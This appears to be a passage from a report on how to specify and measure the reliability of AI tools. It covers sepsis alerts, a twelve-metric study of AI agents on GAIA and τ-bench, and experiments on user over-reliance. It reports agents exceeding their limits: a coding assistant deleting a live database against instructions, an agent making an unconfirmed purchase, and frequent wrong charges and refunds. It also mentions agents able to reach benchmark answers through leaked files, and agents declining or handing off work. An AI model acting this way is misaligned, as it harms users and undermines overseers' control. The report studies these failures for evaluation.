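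The lead times are medians for the patients whom the model caught, so they do not show how many septic patients had a late alert or no alert. At Emory, a quarter of the patients caught had a lead of 0.6 hours or less, and at Oregon a quarter had essentially no lead time. A timeliness requirement would have to state the share of all septic patients who get enough warning.

False alarms remain the main weakness. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces the total but cannot make any single alert more likely to be right. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi also found moderate performance and a high false-positive rate when they evaluated a locally trained model, and their results varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

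The 2026 figures may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis used to mark the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure the new version's effect on deaths.

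The model performed worse at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients tend to have more complex conditions. An earlier study of the first version at nine hospitals found the same pattern, with worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The operating conditions therefore need to name the kind of hospital and its patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

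They also note that COMPOSER and two other competitors, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, have generally reported higher areas than Epic's new version. Those figures come from different hospitals, so they don't establish which model is best. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch was available for 99.34% of a six-month pilot, which leaves about 29 hours of downtime.

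## AI agents measured on twelve reliability metrics

A sepsis model computes the same score whenever it gets the same data, but an AI agent may solve a task on one run and fail the identical task on the next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by searching the web, editing a program or changing an airline booking. If a person approves each change before it takes effect, the agent is a decision-support tool. If the agent makes changes without approval, such as issuing a refund, nobody has a chance to stop a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

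### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues identified four common themes in the safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants. An agent should behave similarly on repeated runs (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), state a confidence that matches its success (predictability) and do little harm when it fails (safety). They measure these four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

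| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
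| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the request is reworded, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
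| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were, among tasks that had any |

For a single task, the formula for the outcome metric is:

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0 if half of them succeed, and 0.36 if four out of five succeed.

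Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60%. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. A tester who estimated the score from five runs per task would, on average, overestimate the second agent's consistency, because runs sometimes agree by luck. Its expected score would be 0.04 + 0.96 ÷ 5, or about 0.23.

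The steady agent is usually easier to manage, since a company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff. But the erratic agent is more useful if somebody can easily check each answer. With five independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving a task at least once, while the steady agent still solves only 60% of tasks. Without a check, the erratic agent's inconsistency is a serious problem, because it gets all five attempts right on only 8% of tasks. A high score doesn't guarantee good answers, since an agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1.

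To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each band

If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and claims 95% confidence in all of them, its calibration is 0.75. If it claimed 70% confidence in all of them, its calibration would be a perfect 1, but the user would still have no idea which 30 answers were wrong. Discrimination measures that separately, with the same count of pairs as the area under the ROC curve:

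discrimination = pairs in which the solved task has the higher confidence ÷ (tasks solved × tasks failed)

The two safety metrics combine into one score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

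### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two standard sets of tasks, or benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised almost every agent's predictability, because an agent that is confident and right is scored as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

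The researchers ran each agent five times on every task and, where the model allowed it, switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. For the prompt metric, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to reword each request in five ways, with the typing errors and abbreviations that real users produce. For the environment metric, they changed formats, such as 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

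They also injected a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. In the published procedure, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. High scores for fault robustness therefore show that agents cope with occasional errors, but they are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a tool that fails one time in five.

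The confidence figures come from asking the agent, after each task, to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. The study used this method because ordinary customers of these models can use it too, whereas most alternatives need access to the model's internals or extra training data. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged rule violations and their severity, so the safety scores depend on its accuracy.

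Princeton HAL's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, describes two corrections made before final publication. The formula for outcome consistency in the early version of the paper mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so outcome consistency figures from that version are not comparable with the current ones. The group also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies of the benchmark on the web.

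### Results for each dimension

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules may make consistent behaviour easier, although they don't rule out other causes. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

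Outcome consistency was modest throughout. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA reports a range of 0.58 to 0.84. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

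Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes. They were less robust to reworded requests, scoring between 0.66 and 1 on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can follow a different line of research, whereas τ-bench offers only a few valid actions. Users rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does, so accuracy measured with fixed wording can overstate the accuracy they will get.

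Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination of all 15 agents, 0.57, which is little better than chance. A user of that agent could not rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

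Rabanser and colleagues also tested abstention on τ-bench by leaving out the tasks where each agent's confidence was lowest. For most models, this raised accuracy no more than leaving out tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A confidence threshold would therefore have reduced the availability of most of these agents without making their remaining answers more accurate.

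Recent models broke far fewer rules. The dashboard has a page of τ-bench results for each model. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that this 2024 model broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives figures equivalent to 6% and 0.60 for a 2026 model. The newer model's violations were about a tenth as frequent but almost as severe. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

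Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but an average of 0.60 is above their medium level. Their scale also makes violations look milder than the judge, GPT-4o, rated them. The judge's instructions classify exposure of personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the metric counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium.

The dashboard still lists the same 15 models. Its newest results are for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were all more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. There are no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for ChatGPT Astra, the model that declined many of the Arctic questions, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses in consistency and discrimination persist in those two models.

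### How far the metrics depend on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For several of them, this is only partly true. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × variance of the success rate across tasks

A variance cannot be negative, so an agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.04 at 60%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. It is also high for very inaccurate agents. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of tasks, which guaranteed it an outcome consistency of at least 0.55. Its actual score of 0.84 tied for the highest.

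The dependence can change a ranking. The table adds figures from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to those for the other two models. The last row rescales each score so that 0 is the lowest possible score at that model's accuracy and 1 is still the highest.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
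| Minimum for that accuracy | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Outcome consistency, rescaled | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest published score, but GPT-5.2 is ahead after rescaling. All three are well above their minimums, so the metric contains information that accuracy does not.

The differences between the three models are too small to support a firm ranking. The published accuracies fit three runs per task better than the five in the study's protocol. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 (26 tasks × 3 runs), and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. If each task was run three times, the runs all agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5, 20 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude 3 Haiku, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.83 reflects a difference of two tasks.

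Accuracy has an even stronger effect on the Brier score. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy. By solving more tasks, such an agent could raise its Brier score from 0.6 to 0.9, and its calibration score by the same amount, without getting any better at recognising its failures. Discrimination is not tied to accuracy in this way, because it depends only on how the agent ranks its successes against its failures.

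Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, which removes much of its dependence on accuracy but makes the score unstable for weak agents. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1 on τ-bench for robustness to both faults and rewording, but it had solved only about a fifth of the tasks to begin with, so it had little performance to lose.

Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with the overall reliability score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation with the individual dimensions is about 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Some of this correlation may exist because developers improved several things at once. Even so, a buyer who already knows an agent's accuracy learns much less from the overall score than from some of the separate metrics.

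The link with accuracy also complicates the claim that reliability lags behind. Average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the two scales use different units and even weak agents start with high reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. The evidence for a lag is stronger where a particular metric stayed flat or fell as accuracy rose, as discrimination did on GAIA.

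Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other ways to separate reliability from accuracy. They also answer the objection that a capable enough agent would need no separate reliability tests, pointing out that current agents are far from perfectly accurate.

### One score for three dimensions and a separate one for safety

The overall reliability score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

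The predictability term is only the Brier score, so discrimination has no separate weight, even though it is the metric that helps users decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average score because serious violations are rare and averaging would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, like an integrity limit in aviation, so high scores on other metrics cannot offset a decline in safety.

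The same reasoning counts against averaging the other three. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.74 for consistency, 0.38 for predictability and 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, which average to an overall reliability of 0.70. Its robustness to rewording doesn't help a customer who needs to know whether the agent has booked the right flight. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to choose their own weights and examine the metrics that matter for their application. They also suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it uses an agent outside a trial, which amounts to setting separate requirements.

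Keeping safety separate only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks or four of the lowest. To distinguish these cases, a company would need to set a limit on the probability of a severe violation.

The benchmark is also far too small to test such a strict limit. If an agent completed 78 independent runs without a severe violation, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of the same 26 tasks are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

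### Recoverability, governability and the missing navigation properties

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how established engineering methods apply to AI. It adopts the four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average times to detect and repair a failure and how often attempts to undo it succeed. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, which includes tracing where stored information came from and deleting it when required.

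Recoverability matters more for agents than for most of the tools in the earlier cases. A sepsis model replaces a wrong score at its next update, but a database that an agent deletes stays deleted unless somebody can restore it. Two agents with identical scores on all twelve metrics could leave their users with very different losses if only one saves a copy before making changes.

Pan and colleagues also use reliability in its engineering sense, so a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. That evidence may no longer hold if the model, the instructions or a tool changes. Rabanser and colleagues argue, in effect, that this definition does not yet transfer to agents. For example, an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list in advance every request or web page it will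 encounter. Each position is reasonable for some products. An airline could define failure and operating conditions for an agent that only handles refunds, but the maker of a general assistant would struggle to do so.

A failure rate also requires a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593 versus 0.083). No comparable field record exists for AI agents. Incident registries describe what went wrong but don't count the tasks agents completed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

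Neither list contains the full set of requirements for aircraft navigation.

| Navigation property | The twelve metrics | The six dimensions of Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Left out on purpose | No dimension for it |
| Continuity | No separate measure of interruptions | Measures of repair and rollback, but no limit on interruptions |
| Integrity | Confidence scores and violation rates, but no limit on unwarned errors | Measures of detection time and blocked actions, but no single limit that combines them |

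Rabanser and colleagues exclude availability because it depends more on the computers that run the agent than on the agent's behaviour. But users need a result whichever one fails, and an agent can also reduce availability by declining tasks. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the case to a person. This is sensible for safety, but without a minimum availability requirement, an agent could score well while leaving most of the work to staff.

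None of the twelve metrics measures continuity separately, although interruptions still affect the results. If a tool fails halfway through a booking and the agent gives up, the run counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had booked the wrong flight. An airline would want to distinguish the two, because a customer with a half-finished booking knows that something is wrong.

Both lists include parts of integrity. Discrimination measures whether low confidence could serve as a warning, and Pan and colleagues propose counting severe actions that go undetected. But their detection time is an average, not a maximum like time-to-alert. The agent study also obtains its confidence score after the task is finished, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

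An integrity requirement for a refund agent could limit the probability that the agent issues a refund more than $50 too high without staff receiving a warning in time to cancel the payment. The $50 is the alert limit, and the cancellation period sets the time-to-alert. To test this requirement, the airline would need many more than 26 tasks, a record of every refund and an independent way to find the wrong ones.

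## Telling users how far to trust the tool: experiments on accuracy figures, confidence and warnings

A confidence score or warning prevents a mistake only if the user acts on it. A tool can meet strict error limits and still lead to bad decisions if users follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when the tool shows them how far to trust each answer.

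### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust calibration means that users rely on the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They can fail by accepting wrong output or by overriding correct output.

| | User follows the tool | User overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

In a task with two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so:

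correct decisions = accuracy × share of right answers followed + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers overridden

If a tool is right 80% of the time, a user who always follows it makes 80% of decisions correctly. A user who follows only 90% of its right answers has to override more than 40% of its wrong ones to do better.

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the user's final decision agrees with the tool, but a user who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, therefore asked people to answer before seeing the tool's answer, and counted how often those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. A switch to a wrong answer counted as over-reliance.

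For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the tool's 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 1 means the person adopted the tool's estimate, and a negative value means the person moved away from it.

### An experiment with 40 income judgements

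Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 American adults to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more or less than $80,000 a year. Participants saw facts such as each person's age, education and weekly working hours. They earned a bonus for correct judgements and learned after each case whether they had been right. Four of the five groups also saw an AI model's answer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the model was right in 32 of the 40.

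One of these groups saw only the model's answer. Another was told at the start that the model was 80% accurate. A third saw the model's confidence in each answer. The last saw the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. To find similar people, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. This second model was right only 66% of the time.

| What participants saw | Average score | Correct out of 40 |
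|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | 31.2 |
| AI's answer | 0.790 | 31.6 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 0.796 | 31.8 |
| Answer and confidence in each case | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 32.6 |

Only the confidence and similar-case groups scored significantly better than the group without AI. The researchers assigned the other four groups at random but collected the data for the group without AI separately, which weakens this comparison.

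Stating the model's overall accuracy raised the odds that participants followed it by about a third, whether its answer was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong answers was not statistically significant. The figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help anyone find the eight wrong answers. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stating any accuracy increased reliance, even 50%, which is no better than chance in a task with two possible answers.

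### Wrong answers with high confidence

Behzad and colleagues also tested misleading signals. For four of the model's eight wrong answers, they chose cases where the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80%, so that both displays gave some reason for doubt. For the other four, both figures were above 80%.

The table gives estimates of how often a typical participant followed the model. They come from applying the published regression results to a 37-year-old who got between seven and eight of the ten practice cases right.

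| Type of case | Answer only | With confidence | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (32 cases) | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| AI wrong, low figure shown (4 cases) | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| AI wrong, high figure shown (4 cases) | 84% | 94% | 91% |

Both displays helped when the figure was low but did harm when it was high. A misleading confidence score almost tripled the odds that participants would follow a wrong answer, and a misleading similar-case figure nearly doubled them. Both increases were statistically significant.

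Neither display significantly reduced how often participants followed the model's eight wrong answers, taken together. Nearly all the benefit of the confidence score came from the 32 cases in which the model was right. On the estimates above, participants who saw the score made about 1.2 more correct decisions by accepting more right answers, and only about 0.1 more by rejecting more wrong ones.

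The experiment probably exaggerates how often a good confidence score misleads users, because the researchers chose the even split. Suppose a well-calibrated tool shows 95% confidence in half of 1,000 cases and 65% in the rest. It makes 25 errors in the high-confidence half and 175 in the other, so only one error in eight is marked 95%. If the tool were overconfident and right in only 85% of the cases marked 95%, it would make 75 high-confidence errors instead of 25. Poor calibration therefore adds errors that users are least likely to catch.

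The same four researchers and a co-author from Harbor UCLA Medical Center apply these results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They recommend showing doctors the tool's accuracy on similar past cases, which they call "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 data do not support so strong a claim. When the tool was wrong but confident, participants who saw the similar-case figure followed its answers more often than those who saw no figure, and slightly less often than those who saw a confidence score. The second difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence-score group scored higher on average overall than the similar-case group. The participants were also members of the public judging incomes, whereas a doctor may have information about a patient that the tool lacks.

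### Other tests of confidence displays

As early as 2006, McGuirl and Sarter published a study of a decision aid for aircraft icing that gave users confidence information updated during use. Behzad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that presenting uncertainty in the right way can help users calibrate their trust.

Larger experiments suggest that showing uncertainty helps modestly. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people predictions about incomes, loans or students' results. People who also saw each prediction's uncertainty decided more accurately than those who saw only the prediction, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). A second experiment, with 600 people, found no difference between four ways of drawing the uncertainty.

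The uncertainty figures in those experiments were better than a working tool could provide, because the researchers knew the right answers and used them to check that high uncertainty matched the model's mistakes. Even so, in the first experiment only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI alone, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

Cao and colleagues got a less encouraging result with images of skin. Fifty people without medical training judged whether each of 15 marks was cancerous, with advice from a model that was right about 12 of them. Showing the model's confidence as a percentage had no detectable effect on whether people switched to its answer, even after the researchers improved the calibration. People responded to confidence only when the screen showed it as a frequency, such as how many of 100 similar images the model would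 classify correctly. No display significantly reduced switching to wrong answers, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect because each person saw only three wrong answers from the model.

The model classified one image of a cancer as harmless, with 94% confidence before recalibration, although 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer on their own. For every image that the model got wrong, participants were less accurate after seeing its advice than before.

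Feedback may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. Marusich and colleagues, like Behzad and colleagues, told participants after each case whether they had been right, so they could learn what a confidence of 60% meant in practice. Cao and colleagues gave no feedback. A nurse who refers a patient for an eye examination may never hear the result, so Cao and colleagues' experiment is closer to her situation.

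But feedback doesn't reliably improve decisions by itself. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples would want a second date. Telling participants the actual outcome increased their trust in the AI but barely improved their predictions. Some adjusted their predictions beyond what the AI advised, and others moved away from its advice, especially after following it had made an earlier prediction worse. Explaining which facts the AI had used did not reliably increase trust and had little effect on participants' accuracy.

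### Descriptions of known weaknesses

A developer who knows where a tool tends to fail can tell users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this on satellite images, photographs of birds and fake hotel reviews. For ten of the 30 cases in each task, some participants saw a statement such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

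With these descriptions, participants did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. The overall score on the reviews and the birds was not significantly higher than with the AI's answer alone, so the evidence that the descriptions themselves helped is at most suggestive.

The descriptions worked as intended on two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed that loss. When judging whether reviews were fake, however, participants did no better on the cases with a warning. They knew the AI was probably wrong about short reviews, but they couldn't judge those reviews well themselves. They improved only on the cases without a warning, where they followed the AI more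 often. A warning helps users correct an error only if they have another way to find the answer.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that were presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

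| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the product was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

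Training in AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

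The effect may have been larger on the three cases with flawed advice. If the physicians did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole difference came from the flawed ones, where it would average 28 points. The physicians were also free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted it.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. It also reports that people defer to a tool more as its answers become harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language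 Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families to get the rating for each case. The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence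 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most relevant result for medical tools, since it concerns physicians, a recent model and a warning about individual cases. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The income experiment suggests that most of the effect came from the traffic light. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because the researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations. If ChatGPT had instead learned a falsehood in training, the rating models might share it and fail to detect the error.

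### Frequent warnings and alarm fatigue

People can also begin to ignore warnings they see continuously, a problem known as alert or alarm fatigue, so Cabrera and colleagues limited their descriptions to a third of the cases. The first version of Epic's sepsis model raised about seven false alarms for every correct alert at Michigan Medicine, so nurses there had good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

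Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive alert threshold less useful, so a hospital that compares thresholds by sensitivity alone can choose the worse one. In an invented example, a low threshold catches 80% of sepsis cases but raises so many false alarms that staff act promptly on only half of the alerts, so they treat 40% of septic patients promptly because of the tool. A higher threshold catches only 60% of cases, but if staff act promptly on 90% of those alerts, they treat 54% of septic patients promptly.

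To make this choice, the hospital needs to know how quickly its staff become less responsive as false alarms increase. The experiments described here are little help, because participants saw a few dozen cases at most in a short session, and alarm fatigue may take weeks to develop.

Users also need to know what a warning means. In the income task, participants still followed about half of the wrong answers that came with a low confidence figure. This may have been reasonable, because with two possible answers, a confidence of 65% means the model is still more likely to be right than wrong. Following it is sensible unless the user can do better than 65% alone. A developer who wants users to disregard such answers has to withhold them or clearly mark them as unusable.

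### Teams of people and AI

On average, a person and an AI tool together don't outperform the better of the two alone, as they would if people could reliably recognise the tool's errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

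Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so there is less evidence for the loss than for the gain. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same three researchers found the same pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain against the better partner when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

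The result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that the combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person who is good at a task is probably also good at spotting wrong answers to it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the same analysis in which people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but their overrides left it 4 points below that of the AI alone.

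Physicians can show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that knew only the model's score would have expected a much larger benefit from buying it.

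### The case for specifying only joint performance

These results support a simple alternative to separate requirements: a buyer could specify only how well the person and the tool perform together. The final decision affects patients, and a joint measure includes everything that shapes that decision, such as the tool's accuracy, the screen design and the user's training. A joint requirement would also stop a developer from claiming credit for a better model that doesn't improve decisions.

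Researchers already run tests of this kind. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways of combining AI with the work of 70 clinicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) designed a simulation to measure diagnostic benefit and over-reliance before a tool reaches patients. A developer who skips such tests has to guess how users will respond, and the experiments above show that the guess could easily be wrong.

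However, a joint trial cannot test for rare failures. As with the runway network's faults, it would take about 30,000 independent decisions without serious harm to show that such harm follows fewer than one decision in 10,000. At six cases each, that would require 5,000 physicians, and the 2026 trial had 72.

Planting errors makes a small trial more informative, because it measures what people do once the tool is wrong. The result can then go into a calculation with two parts:

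risk of a wrong decision = P(tool is wrong without an effective warning) × P(user follows the wrong answer)

If the tool gives a wrong answer without a warning in one case in 1,000 and users follow 80% of such answers, 8 decisions in 10,000 will be wrong for this reason. The developer can estimate the rate of unwarned errors from many thousands of past cases, without involving physicians, and can estimate how often users follow them from a trial. This calculation requires measuring the tool's unwarned errors separately, which a requirement for joint performance alone would not ensure.

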